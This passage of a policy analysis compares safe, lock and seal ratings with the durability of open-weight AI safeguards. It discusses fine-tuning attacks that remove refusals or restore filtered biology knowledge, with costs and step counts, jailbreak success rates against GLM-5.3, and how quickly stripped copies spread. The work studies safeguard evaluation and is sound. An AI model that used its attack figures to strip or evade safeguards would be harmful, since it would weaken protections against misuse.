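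| Equipment | Standard to specially made | Mostly chips that anyone can rent |

Evaluators convert the levels into points and add them up. The total places the attack in one of several bands, from "basic" to "beyond high". A product passes at a given band if no attacker at or below that band can break it. If evaluators know of weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they record them as residual vulnerabilities, and the product can still pass.

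An open-weight model would score badly because of how the developer releases it. A person attacking a chip may need dozens of samples, since a failed attempt can destroy one, and may have only brief access to the system that uses it. A person attacking an open-weight model has a private copy, can duplicate it without limit, and runs little risk of detection while working on it. The developer can make the attack harder mainly by increasing the time and expertise it requires.

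Data filtering might also add points under equipment. If an attacker has to assemble a hazardous dataset that nobody sells, that dataset resembles a specially made tool. This would be a reason to score filtering above refusal training even when both take similar compute to remove, though only while the dataset stays private.

The point values are conventions. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets authorities adjust them for different technologies. The methodology also allows one factor to substitute for another, as when an expert finishes in a day what would take a beginner a month. It does not convert an attacker's motivation into a probability of attack, though it notes that highly motivated people are likely to acquire the skill and resources they need. A score therefore describes the attacker that a product can withstand, and someone else has to judge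 whether a stronger one is likely to appear.

### Work factor and its limits in software

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. They added two from physical security, which they warned applied only imperfectly to computers. The first, work factor, is to compare the resources needed to get past a barrier with those of the likely attacker. The second, compromise recording, is to keep a reliable record of a break-in, even if you can't prevent it.

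Work factor is easy to calculate when an attacker can only guess. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Typing them all by hand would take days, while a computer trying a million a second would finish in under half a second. But attackers look for ways to avoid guessing. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that in the early 1970s, "tiger teams" of testers systematically found flaws that let them into software systems. Nobody had enough experience to estimate the work needed to find the next flaw.

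An intruder who gets into a computer may be able to erase the evidence that compromise recording depends on. A thief can't easily mend a broken physical seal, but seals also depend on someone coming back to check them. A developer can't make that check on copies of a model on other people's machines.

Work factor, the effort an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard, is also hard to measure when the safeguard is in released weights. Researchers can count the steps a particular attack takes, but not the steps the best attack would take, because nobody knows what that attack is. SpecDef, for example, withstood every fine-tuning setting its developers tried, but they then devised a workaround that defeated it.

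Known kinds of attack can also become easier. When burglars get better drills, a safe tester can buy the same drills and test again, but software attack tools change faster. Slides from a working group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, list AI agents as a "new topic" in estimating how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. If agents can do much of the work to remove a safeguard, a score based on human skill and time will soon overstate the safeguard's resistance.

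### Naming the attacker

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, suggest the TL-15 rating for safes as an example for AI developers. The rating covers only an expert working with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They argue that a developer who calls a safeguard durable without such limits has to test it against every change an attacker could make to the weights. The alternative is to define a narrower threat model, which states the attackers and methods the safeguard is meant to withstand, and to test thoroughly within it.

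TAR and RepNoise were chosen for the re-test that overturned their original results because their developers had clearly stated their threat models and what would count as failure. Both sets of developers limited their claims to certain fine-tuning attacks.

The defences still failed within these limits. Qi and colleagues repeated RepNoise's original test five times, with the same model and settings but some random variation between runs. At two of the attack strengths, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. The developers' reported result fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the most harmful model.

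A rating therefore needs more than a stated threat model. Testers of safes also have to search for the attack that gives the lowest score within the rules, and durability claims for AI safeguards have often lacked such a search. TamperBench comes closer because it searches for the most damaging settings.

### Why one opened model differs from one opened safe

A thief who has opened one TL-15 safe may have learned something, but still has to spend about as long on the next, bringing the tools, doing the cutting and risking discovery again. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model can put the result online, where everyone else can download it without repeating the work. The biggest weakness in comparing models to safes is therefore that a model's rating may describe an obstacle that only the first attacker meets.

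Evaluators who rate chips under the Common Criteria assume that finding a vulnerability produces a step-by-step script for attacking another copy of the product. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) has evaluators give one score for finding an attack and another for repeating it, then add the two because a complete attack needs both. It also mentions the case where someone publishes a script on the internet. Both this document and the European Union's version, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), cover time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

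Adding the scores makes sense for a smartcard, since a person with the script still needs a card and the means to attack it, but it would be misleading for a model. If the first removal took a team of experts three months, the total would be high and would stay high even after they posted the stripped model for anyone to use. The scores are worth keeping separate, but whoever decides on release needs to consider both. How much weight each deserves depends on how many people want the model stripped and how likely the first person to strip it is to share the result.

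Resistance tests are more reliable for model weights than for safes. Under EN 1143-1, a test report should state that its results apply only to the sample tested, since another safe from the same factory might have a weaker weld. Every copy of a set of weights is identical, so a test result for one copy holds for all of them, and an attack that succeeds on one also works on the rest.

The comparison with safes, locks and chips works better for a safeguard whose removal stays private, or for one that only has to hold briefly. A criminal group that strips the safeguards from a model for its own use may have good reason not to share it, and the next group then has to repeat the work. But a developer who wants credit on that basis has to argue that the first attacker won't publish the stripped model, even though thousands of such models are already available for download.

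### A label for a model

A label like the one on a safe would have to state who attacks, with what, for how long and what counts as getting in. For a model, it should also give the cost of using a copy that someone else has stripped. The table fills in such a label for the filtered biology model, using the results from the previous section:

| Entry on the label | The filtered biology model |
|---|---|
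| What the safeguard protects | Knowledge of dual-use biology |
| Attacker | Someone who can fine-tune a model and already has suitable training text |
| Attack tested | Fine-tuning, with more than one setting |
| What counts as removal | 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test |
| Lowest result | About 126 steps |
| Cost of the first removal | Probably under $100 of computing; perhaps tens of thousands of dollars more for an attacker who has to assemble the data |
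| Cost of each later use | A download, if the first attacker shares the model |
| Known failures | Fine-tuning combined with hazardous text supplied to the model |
| Cost to ordinary users | No loss on general tests |
| Date of the lowest result | 2026 |

This sounds much less impressive than "resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning", but it is more useful to a reviewer. The reviewer could see that the safeguard offers very little protection against a well-funded laboratory, and that for amateurs who have no training data, getting the data may be the main obstacle.

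The entry that defines removal needs the most care. A hole of six square inches is the same in every safe, but a score of 60 per cent on a quiz may mean little if the model can't help with laboratory work. The tester should also check, as TamperBench does, that the attack hasn't damaged the model's general ability. Safe testers don't have this problem, because burning a hole in the door doesn't usually ruin the contents.

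The date on a model's resistance label matters more than the date on a safe's. A label issued in 2024 would have greatly overstated TAR's resistance, judging by later tests. A buyer can still learn something about the thickness of the steel from an old safe's grade, but a reviewer assessing a model would need to know whether anyone had tried the newest attacks since the label was issued. The issuer would therefore have to lower or withdraw labels as better attacks appear, even though the developer can't withdraw the weights. Before release, the reviewer should ask what score would still be acceptable if the label later turned out to be too high.

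## Tamper evidence, alarms and response times

A safe door that takes 15 minutes to break open won't stop a burglar who has the whole weekend. The delay is useful because a neighbour may hear the drill or an alarm may go off, and guards may arrive before the door gives way. People who design building security therefore seldom judge a barrier by its delay alone. They also consider how soon someone would notice the attack and how long help would take to arrive.

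In its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says a protection system at a nuclear site has to detect intruders, delay them and respond to them. The handbook draws partly on a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The IAEA assumes that every barrier can eventually fail, and it counts delay as a help to responders only if it comes after the first detection. Detection is complete only once someone has checked whether an intruder or a stray dog triggered the sensor.

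This reasoning leads to the principle of timely detection, which says that when an intruder is detected, the remaining delay must be longer than the time responders need. Kane and Kodlick (1983), in *Access Denial Systems*, described delay as a way to allow time for assessment and response, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's training slides, *PPS Design* (2025), still list "delay after detection" among their principles.

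### One break-in, with and without an alarm

*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military guide to designing alarm systems, gives example timings for an intrusion. The intruder climbs a fence (8 to 10 seconds), runs across open ground, breaks through an outer door (1 to 2 minutes) and then a hardened inner door (2 to 4 minutes), and works inside for 3 minutes. The guide's total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the midpoints of the ranges if the run takes a minute. For further delay times, the guide refers designers to *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia.

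Suppose guards need five minutes to check an alarm and reach the room. The intruder's total time is the same in every row below, but the outcome depends on where the first alarm is:

| First alarm | Time the intruder still needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the fence, as the intruder gets over | 8 minutes 30 seconds | Guards arrive with 3½ minutes to spare |
| Contact on the outer door, as it opens | 6 minutes | Guards arrive with a minute to spare |
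| Contact on the inner door, as it opens | 3 minutes | Guards arrive two minutes late |
| None | Irrelevant | Nobody comes |

Now suppose the owner buys an inner door that takes 30 minutes to break instead of 3. With an alarm on the outer door, the guards' margin grows from one minute to 28. With an alarm only on the inner door, the guards still arrive two minutes late, because the extra delay comes before the alarm. With no alarm, the intruder leaves 27 minutes later.

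Delay without an alarm can still help if people check the building. If a guard passes every two hours and the intruder starts at a random moment, the original break-in has about a 7 per cent chance of overlapping with a check. The stronger door raises that to about 30 per cent. An intruder who watches the guard leave before starting would cut both figures to zero.

A strong door may also deter people from trying to break in. The IAEA treats deterrence as a separate benefit from delay and warns that it is difficult to measure. A lack of attacks doesn't prove that a site's security deterred anyone, because perhaps nobody wanted to attack it.

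### Devices that respond by themselves

Some devices don't need guards because they respond to tampering themselves. The US standard FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that hold and use encryption keys. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the standard's four security levels as increasing and "qualitative", so they can't be converted into minutes of delay.

The physical requirements distinguish three properties. Tamper resistance makes interference harder, tamper evidence makes it visible afterwards, and tamper response responds while it is happening. According to AMD's primer *Physical Security* (2024), level 1 requires only production-grade parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that detects when a cover or door is opened and immediately erases the unprotected keys. At level 4, detection and response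 must cover the whole enclosure, so drilling through the side should also trigger them. A summary by the testing company atsec (2019) gives the same progression.

A level 2 device may be easy to open, since its seal only has to show that someone has opened it. A level 3 device automatically erases its keys when someone opens it, so the time available for a response hardly matters. Erasing the keys works only if the attacker has no other copy of them.

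Some AI defences aim to make a model's general ability collapse under harmful fine-tuning, much as some chips erase their keys when someone tampers with them. A thief who triggers the erasure usually can't try again, but an attacker who ruins one copy of a model can start over from the original file.

### Forced, covert and surreptitious entry

US government containers for classified papers have separate ratings for three kinds of entry. Forced entry leaves obvious damage. In covert entry, the intruder repairs the damage well enough that an ordinary user wouldn't notice, though a qualified inspector would. Surreptitious entry leaves no trace that the inspector could find.

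The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives these requirements for the types now in production:

| Container | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Class 6 | No requirement | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| Class 5-W, for weapons only | 10 minutes | No requirement | No requirement |

The GSA, which buys this equipment for the US government, lists the same figures in man-minutes and man-hours (GSA, 2026), so two people working together would use up ten man-minutes in five minutes.

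A Class 6 cabinet can hold Top Secret papers without having to withstand a crowbar for even a minute, because revealing a break-in matters more for papers than resisting force. If someone rips the cabinet open, its owner will know and can change codes, warn people or cancel plans, but if someone photographs the papers and leaves no trace, the owner will keep relying on secrets that an enemy has read. For weapons, resisting force matters more, because a quiet theft of rifles is no better than a noisy one and the gap on the rack will show that someone took them.

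A single number can't describe the resistance time of a Class 6 cabinet, which could be anything from zero to 20 hours depending on whether the intruder cares about being found out. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model usually has no reason to care about being found out.

### What the container has to come with

Storage rules combine the container with a way of catching an intruder. The table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage*, as it stood in July 2026. "Layered security" means several complementary controls around the area, which the regulation calls security-in-depth.

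| Information and storage | What else the rules require |
|---|---|
| Top Secret, in an approved container | A check every two hours, an alarm that staff answer within 15 minutes, or layered security and a high-grade lock |
| Top Secret, in an open storage area with layered security | An alarm that staff answer within 15 minutes |
| Top Secret, in an open storage area without it | An alarm that staff answer within 5 minutes |
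| Secret, in an approved container or vault | No further check or alarm |
| Secret, in an open storage area | Layered security, plus a check every four hours or an alarm that staff answer within 30 minutes |

An open storage area is a room where papers can stay out on shelves, so an intruder has less in the way and responders have to arrive sooner. ISOO (2012), the office that oversees these rules, added that the extra controls for Top Secret containers also apply to vaults.

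Some of these times fit the container ratings better than others. A lone intruder would need 20 hours to get into a Class 5 or 6 container without leaving a trace, and would have to avoid about ten of the two-hourly checks. A covert entry takes one person 30 minutes, so an alarm with a 15-minute response should be fast enough. But a forced entry could take only 10 minutes, or less with a Class 6 cabinet, and be over before the 15 minutes are up. An alarm on the room or building would help because it would go off earlier. Without one, staff may find only a broken cabinet, though they would know what had happened. The regulation doesn't explain its figures, so the good fits may be partly luck.

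Checks and alarms aren't equivalent, although the rules often allow either. *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a US defence checklist on STIG Viewer, warns that checks every four hours can't provide the immediate detection and response of a properly installed alarm, and requires a risk assessment before choosing between them.

Under the rules, Secret papers can be kept in an approved container without an extra check or alarm, but Top Secret papers cannot, because their disclosure would do more damage. A reviewer could treat a model's safeguards the same way, accepting delay alone for moderately dangerous abilities and requiring detection and response for the most dangerous ones. But a cabinet normally stands in an office where people would notice a hole in it, while nobody is in a position to notice changes to a downloaded model.

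### Seals that fail in under a minute

Tests of seals suggest that a safeguard shouldn't get a lot of credit just because it is meant to provide detection, even if delay without detection deserves less credit. A seal is a device, such as a strip of tape or a numbered cable, that should show whether someone has opened a container. Defeating a seal means opening the container and closing it again without leaving signs that the usual inspection would find. Tearing the seal off doesn't count, because the inspector would see that it was gone.

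Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report defeating all 94 types of seal they studied at Los Alamos National Laboratory, most of which were in widespread use. The 132 successful attacks took one well-practised person an average of 4.3 minutes, with a range from 3 seconds to 125 minutes, and the average cost of tools, supplies and services was $56. More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat, about one extra second for each extra dollar of price.

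*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported the same pattern for 198 seals and 289 attacks. It also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people used it, could greatly improve it, but that users almost never made them. *Research on Improving Cargo Security* (Johnston, 2006) updated the totals to 244 seals and 393 attacks. The attacks took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. About 19 per cent of these seals had some role in nuclear safeguards.

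The 2006 times cover only work at the container, which may partly explain why they are shorter than the 1996 times. Practice and preparation also take time, although the median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes. The testers were specialists, and Johnston and Garcia thought that guards who knew the most likely attacks and watched for them would catch far more. Even so, every seal tested fell far short of reliably recording every entry.

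Johnston partly blamed the seals' basic design. An ordinary seal has to keep a record of being opened until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to erase the record or fit a counterfeit seal. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store secret information from the start and erase it when they detect tampering. The intruder then has no record to erase and can't restore the lost information. He gave no defeat times for these seals, so it isn't clear how much better they are.

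Model weights already have something like a tamper-evident seal. A developer can publish a checksum, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly give a different string. With a good modern checksum, nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file match. This is much better evidence of tampering than a strip of tape, but it protects only people who want the original model and check their copy. It does nothing against an attacker who alters a private copy, because nobody else will check that copy.

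### A break-in that nobody can see

Fine-tuning the filtered biology model on two rented chips would not alert its developer. The company renting out the chips might notice, but an overnight job on two chips would look much like any other customer's work.

So there is no moment of detection from which to count the remaining delay. Making the safeguard ten times more durable would only make the attacker finish later, as the 30-minute door does in the building with no alarm, because nobody is on the way to stop them. A tip-off might lead the police to one attacker, but all the other copies would stay in circulation.

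That removes the usual reason for crediting a barrier. The remaining reasons are that the work of removing a safeguard may put some people off, which the IAEA would call deterrence, and that defenders can start preparing on the day of release without waiting for an alarm. A developer who compares a safeguard to a rated safe should therefore say whether the claimed delay is meant to deter people, give defenders time to prepare, or both.

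### Partial replacements for the alarm

Developers can regain some ability to detect and respond to tampering, but mostly by withholding part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to do this as intermediate steps before a full release.

| Measure | Does it restore detection? | Does it restore response? | Is it an open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, but users may disguise harmful data | Yes, the developer can end access | No |
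| Staged access | Until the weights are public | Until the weights are public | Only at the last stage |
| Splitting the model between user and developer | Partly, since use still goes through the developer | Yes, unless attackers rebuild the missing part | No |
| Locking the model to approved hardware | Only if the hardware detects tampering | Only if the hardware can disable the model | No |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, the developer handles every input | Yes, the developer can refuse | No |
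| Tracing modified models | Only for models that people share or expose | Hosts can remove copies they control | Yes |

Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to a building with an alarm, but the alarm can miss attacks. In several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on breaking safeguards, researchers broke them through hosted fine-tuning services. Detecting deliberately disguised training data is still an open problem.

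Staged access starts with a small group of users and widens over time, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before releasing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as one of these stages would usually leave the data unrestricted, to see how people might really misuse the model, and that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. That may be optimistic, because an attacker who expects the weights to be public in three months can avoid all monitoring by waiting. A trial period with few attempts to remove the safeguards is therefore weak evidence that few people want to remove them.

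A trial would be more informative if it detected removal. If users removed the safeguards within two days, the developer would know how little calendar time the safeguards provide, and could still cancel the release.

When a model is split, some of it runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. If the developer keeps only a small part, attackers can easily reconstruct it. Reconstructing a larger part is probably harder, but nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share withheld. The two machines also have to exchange data for every word or word fragment the model produces, which makes the model slow.

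Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. In principle, the chips could erase the key to the model when someone opened them, as a level 3 or 4 cryptographic module does. That would be real tamper response, provided no unlocked copy existed elsewhere. Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking would be practical for most users, because it needs specialised hardware, and they expect it to help with safety only in niche cases.

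Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt users' inputs for it, so every request would still have to pass through the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but even the small filtered biology model has 6.9 billion.

These withheld or locked versions may be worth offering, but a developer can't count their alarms towards the safety of a later open release. Once the full weights are public, an attacker can use them instead of the monitored version.

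### Tracing models after release

Tracing is the only measure in the table that works after a full open release. Developers can build a watermark into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that identifies the model or as a faint pattern in the numbers. Marks that depend on the text-generation software are less useful here, because users can switch that software off. Casper and colleagues also describe methods that need no mark. One reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone, and another uses statistical tests to check whether two models were trained independently.

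These methods can show that a model descends from, say, gpt-oss, but most descendants are harmless adaptations. Someone still has to test whether a descendant still has its safeguards, much as a guard has to check what set off a sensor. Testing the thousands of models on a hosting site is expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that such sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Tracing methods that compare weights also need a copy of the model, which a criminal group running a model without safeguards on its own computers won't provide.

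Tracing a stripped model can't make the safeguard's delay more useful against the first attacker, because the safeguard has already failed by the time anyone finds the model. It could still protect against people who hoped to download that attacker's work. If hosting sites removed stripped copies within hours, unskilled users would have to look in less convenient places or remove the safeguard themselves, and a safeguard that was hard to remove would deserve more credit for delaying them. But sites would have to act on what they found, and many stripped models are still available on Hugging Face even though their makers make them easy to find by advertising them as uncensored.

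## What a delay is worth against different attackers

Nobody can see when someone removes a safeguard from a downloaded model, so a delay helps only if it makes some people give up or if defenders prepare in the meantime. How many people give up depends partly on how much time and money removal takes and on whether they have to do it themselves.

### What removal costs

The computing is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and even the heaviest attack on the filtered biology model cost about $100.

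Running a stripped model usually costs far more than stripping it. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI published in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, runs on hardware that costs an estimated $5,000 to $15,000 (jyn, *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, 2026). Lee found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). A safeguard that adds $100 to the cost of stripping the model won't deter an attacker with that kind of budget.

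Data may be a bigger obstacle, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck it is. An attacker needs very little data to undo refusals, but replacing filtered knowledge could cost the tens of thousands of dollars that O'Brien and colleagues suggested. That would stop most people working alone, but not a criminal group with a steady income.

The expertise an attacker needs is harder to estimate. Petropoulos and colleagues say that removing safeguards takes little expertise, which seems right for refusals. But restoring filtered knowledge means judging which documents are accurate and worth training on, which is hard for an amateur. A trained biologist could do it but needs the model's help less. So the data obstacle is probably greatest for the people the model would help most, at least until someone shares a good dataset.

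Some attackers don't need to change the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the previous version. Getting round a safeguard therefore costs at most as much as fine-tuning, and may cost close to nothing.

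### Who is trying to get past it

Once a safeguard is a noticeable obstacle, making it more durable adds little protection against opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model only when it is easy. A safeguard that takes a day and $100 to remove may stop them about as well as one that takes a year and $1 million, because removing either is more trouble than they will go to.

A sophisticated attacker has the skill, money and motive to keep trying to remove a safeguard, and also has alternatives to the released model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, lists several: stealing another model's weights, training their own model on a hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries, or downloading a comparable model from another country. For these attackers, the delay ends when the quickest of these routes succeeds, even if the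 safeguard is still intact.

For people who download a model that someone else has stripped of its safeguards, the delay lasts until the first stripped copy appears where they can find it. Casper and colleagues note that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most of the people using those generators probably didn't modify them.

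Opportunistic attackers can easily become downloaders, because a person who would never fine-tune a model may well search for an "uncensored" copy. A developer who wants credit for deterring opportunistic attackers therefore has to say how long it will take for copies without the safeguards to become easy to find, and what happens after that.

### When several people try at once

Suppose ten people start trying to remove a model's safeguards on the day of its release. They work independently, and each would take 30 days on average. If their completion times follow an exponential distribution, the first will finish after an average of three days.

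Under an exponential distribution, a person who hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing on any given day, however long they have been trying. Here that chance is about one in 30. Ten people together succeed at ten times the rate, so the average wait for the first to finish is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 days. The chance that none of them has finished after a week is about 10 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for one person alone.

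Making the safeguard twice as hard to remove would double the average wait to six days, but if the model were popular enough to attract twenty people instead of ten, the wait would fall back to three. The main reason to be sceptical of removal times measured on a single attacker is that the wait also depends on how many people want to remove the safeguard, which the developer doesn't control.

The wait for a public copy is longer if few of the ten attackers would publish the result. If only two would, the first public copy should appear after 15 days on average. The other eight could still use their own copies.

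The exponential assumption also makes sharing look too powerful in some cases, since it allows a lucky person to finish almost at once. If every attempt instead needs 20 days of data collection, followed by trial and error that takes 10 days on average, one person still needs 30 days on average, but the first of ten now needs 21. Adding people shortens only the trial and error, because everyone still has to collect the data. A safeguard that imposes fixed work is therefore worth more than one that attackers sometimes beat by chance, as with RepNoise, whose protection varied a lot from run to run. This advantage disappears if the attackers pool their data.

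In practice, attackers can remove a safeguard quickly. Z.AI released GLM-5.3-flash the week before jyn wrote about it on 4 September 2026, and by then a group had already published a version without its refusals. The safeguard therefore delayed anyone willing to use a stranger's copy by about a week. This is one case, and refusal training is the easiest kind of safeguard to undo, but it is the kind most open-weight models have.

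### Removing the safeguard or going elsewhere

A sophisticated attacker gains a dangerous ability when they remove the safeguard or find an adequate substitute, whichever comes first, so substitutes limit what even a very durable safeguard can achieve. Commey applies a rule of this form to the time people need to get a published model working. In his main analysis, sophisticated attackers strip safeguards immediately.

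If the safeguard instead takes *D* years to remove, the same rule gives the time that it can be expected to gain:

(1 − *e*^(−*λD*)) / *λ*

Here *λ* is the rate at which substitutes arrive, so the average wait for one is 1/*λ* years. An extra day of durability delays the attacker only if no substitute has arrived by that day. The chance that none has arrived after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*), which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. Adding up these chances from release until the safeguard fails gives the formula.

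Commey's baseline value for *λ* is 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of about 12.6 months. He chose this value to illustrate the model and didn't estimate it from data, so the results are illustrations too. The table also shows what happens if substitutes take four months on average (*λ* = 3):

| Time needed to remove the safeguard | Time gained if substitutes take 12.6 months on average | Time gained if substitutes take 4 months on average |
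|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6.9 days | 6.8 days |
| 30 days | 29 days | 27 days |
| 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 1 year | 7.7 months | 3.8 months |
| 5 years | 12.5 months | 4.0 months |

A one-week delay is worth nearly the full week because a substitute is unlikely to appear that soon. A one-year delay loses about a third of its value at Commey's rate and about two thirds at the faster rate. If substitutes take four months on average, extending a safeguard's life from one year to five adds only about six days to its value.

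With safeguards as weak as current ones, how much a delay helps depends heavily on whether someone shares a stripped copy, and hardly at all on substitutes. If somebody publishes a stripped copy after three days, *D* is three days for everyone who trusts that copy, even if they would have needed a month to do the work themselves. Substitutes would become the main limit only if developers learned to build safeguards that lasted many months.

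The same formula applies to honest users whom the safeguard blocks. Commey assumes that defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 per year, more slowly than sophisticated attackers. A one-year block would then delay defenders by about 8.6 months, compared with 7.7 months for the attackers. He makes this point about withholding a model altogether, where it is stronger, because defenders can use most of a safeguarded model from the first day and lose only what it refuses to do. In computer security that may still be a lot, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

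The comparison also depends on whether attackers or defenders find substitutes faster, which nobody has measured. Commey gives a contrasting example in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and attackers at 0.2. Releasing the model would then add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected ability after a year as to the defenders', so holding it back would mostly hinder the attackers.

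### How soon a substitute appears

For many attackers the most convenient substitute is another open-weight model, so it helps to know how far open models trail closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones, using a general ability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

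Other estimates of the lag in general ability are somewhat longer. In a spring 2026 analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months from January 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that a model released in June 2026 matched a closed one from the previous December.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October that the best open model was about six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores used for this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

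Epoch AI's estimate mostly agrees with the four to seven months that AISI reported in July, although it looks worse for open models. AISI measured the lag between release dates, while Epoch AI measured it as of October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for almost two months. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the lag on its tests has shortened.

These lags are a better guide to substitutes than Commey's 12.6 months, but as he points out, a lag between release dates isn't the same as the time a particular attacker needs. An attacker who steals a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one. Others may have to wait longer because they can't run the open model when it arrives. The developer of Kimi K3, for instance, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

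Substitutes also arrive more regularly than an exponential distribution implies. If attackers can count on an equally good open model in about six months, and not much sooner, the time gained is the safeguard's life or six months, whichever is shorter. A safeguard that lasts three months therefore gains all three, while one that lasts a year gains only six months.

A developer who opened a model as good as the best closed ones could therefore hope to delay sophisticated attackers by two to seven months, if the safeguard lasted that long. Most open releases gain less time because they aren't at the frontier. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index (337 against 323). If that index is a fair guide to dangerous abilities, even an unbreakable safeguard on Ergo would not have delayed an attacker who could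 run Kimi and get past its safeguards. It would have helped only if Ergo had some dangerous ability that Kimi lacked, or was much easier to run.

The value of one developer's safeguard depends on what other developers do. If all the leading open-weight developers built safeguards that lasted a year, attackers would have fewer usable substitutes, and each safeguard would delay them for longer. A reviewer who looks at one release at a time could correctly conclude each time that a durable safeguard is worth almost nothing, because attackers can switch to a model without one.

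### When a removable safeguard is better than none

Against opportunistic attackers the calculation is different, because what matters is how many of them never try. Commey compares two open releases of the same model, one with safeguards and one without. He assumes that sophisticated attackers gain equally from both, so any advantage from the safeguards comes mainly from opportunistic misuse that they deter. Against this he sets the protective work that they obstruct and the benefits that other users lose. The safeguards are worth having if

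(*δm* − *βfd* − *b*) / *ρ* + *I* > 0

where

- *m* is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and *δ* is the share that they deter;
- *d* is the protection that defenders can produce with the model, *f* is the share they lose because of the safeguards, and *β* converts protection into the same units as harm;
- *b* is the yearly benefit that other users lose;
- *ρ* is the discount rate, and dividing by it turns a permanent yearly amount into a single sum;
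- *I* is the extra irreversible loss from a release without safeguards.

Commey gives illustrative values for everything except *β*. With *β* set at 1, so that a unit of protection prevents one unit of harm, the sum is:

| Term | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse deterred | 0.62 × 0.62 | +0.384 |
| Protection lost | 1 × 0.13 × 1.50 | −0.195 |
| Other benefits lost | 0.40 − 0.34 | −0.060 |
| Net gain per year | | +0.129 |
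| Net gain as a single sum | 0.129 ÷ 0.35 | +0.370 |
| Irreversible loss avoided | 0.52 − 0.38 | +0.140 |
| Total | | +0.510 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the sign and the relative sizes are meaningful. With these values, removable safeguards are clearly better than none, even though they don't delay sophisticated attackers at all. They would stop being worthwhile if they deterred less than about a third of opportunistic misuse, or if *β* were above about 1.9. The limit on *β* matters more in computer security, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers, than in biology, where few people protecting the public need a chatbot's help with the most dangerous details.

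The 62 per cent deterrence is the least certain value. Commey says nobody has measured how many attackers could act only with easy public access, or how much harm they would do. He also treats deterrence as permanent, although stripped copies would erode it. If half of the people the safeguards would have deterred download a stripped copy instead, deterrence falls to 31 per cent and the total drops to about −0.04, so the safeguards do slightly more harm than good.

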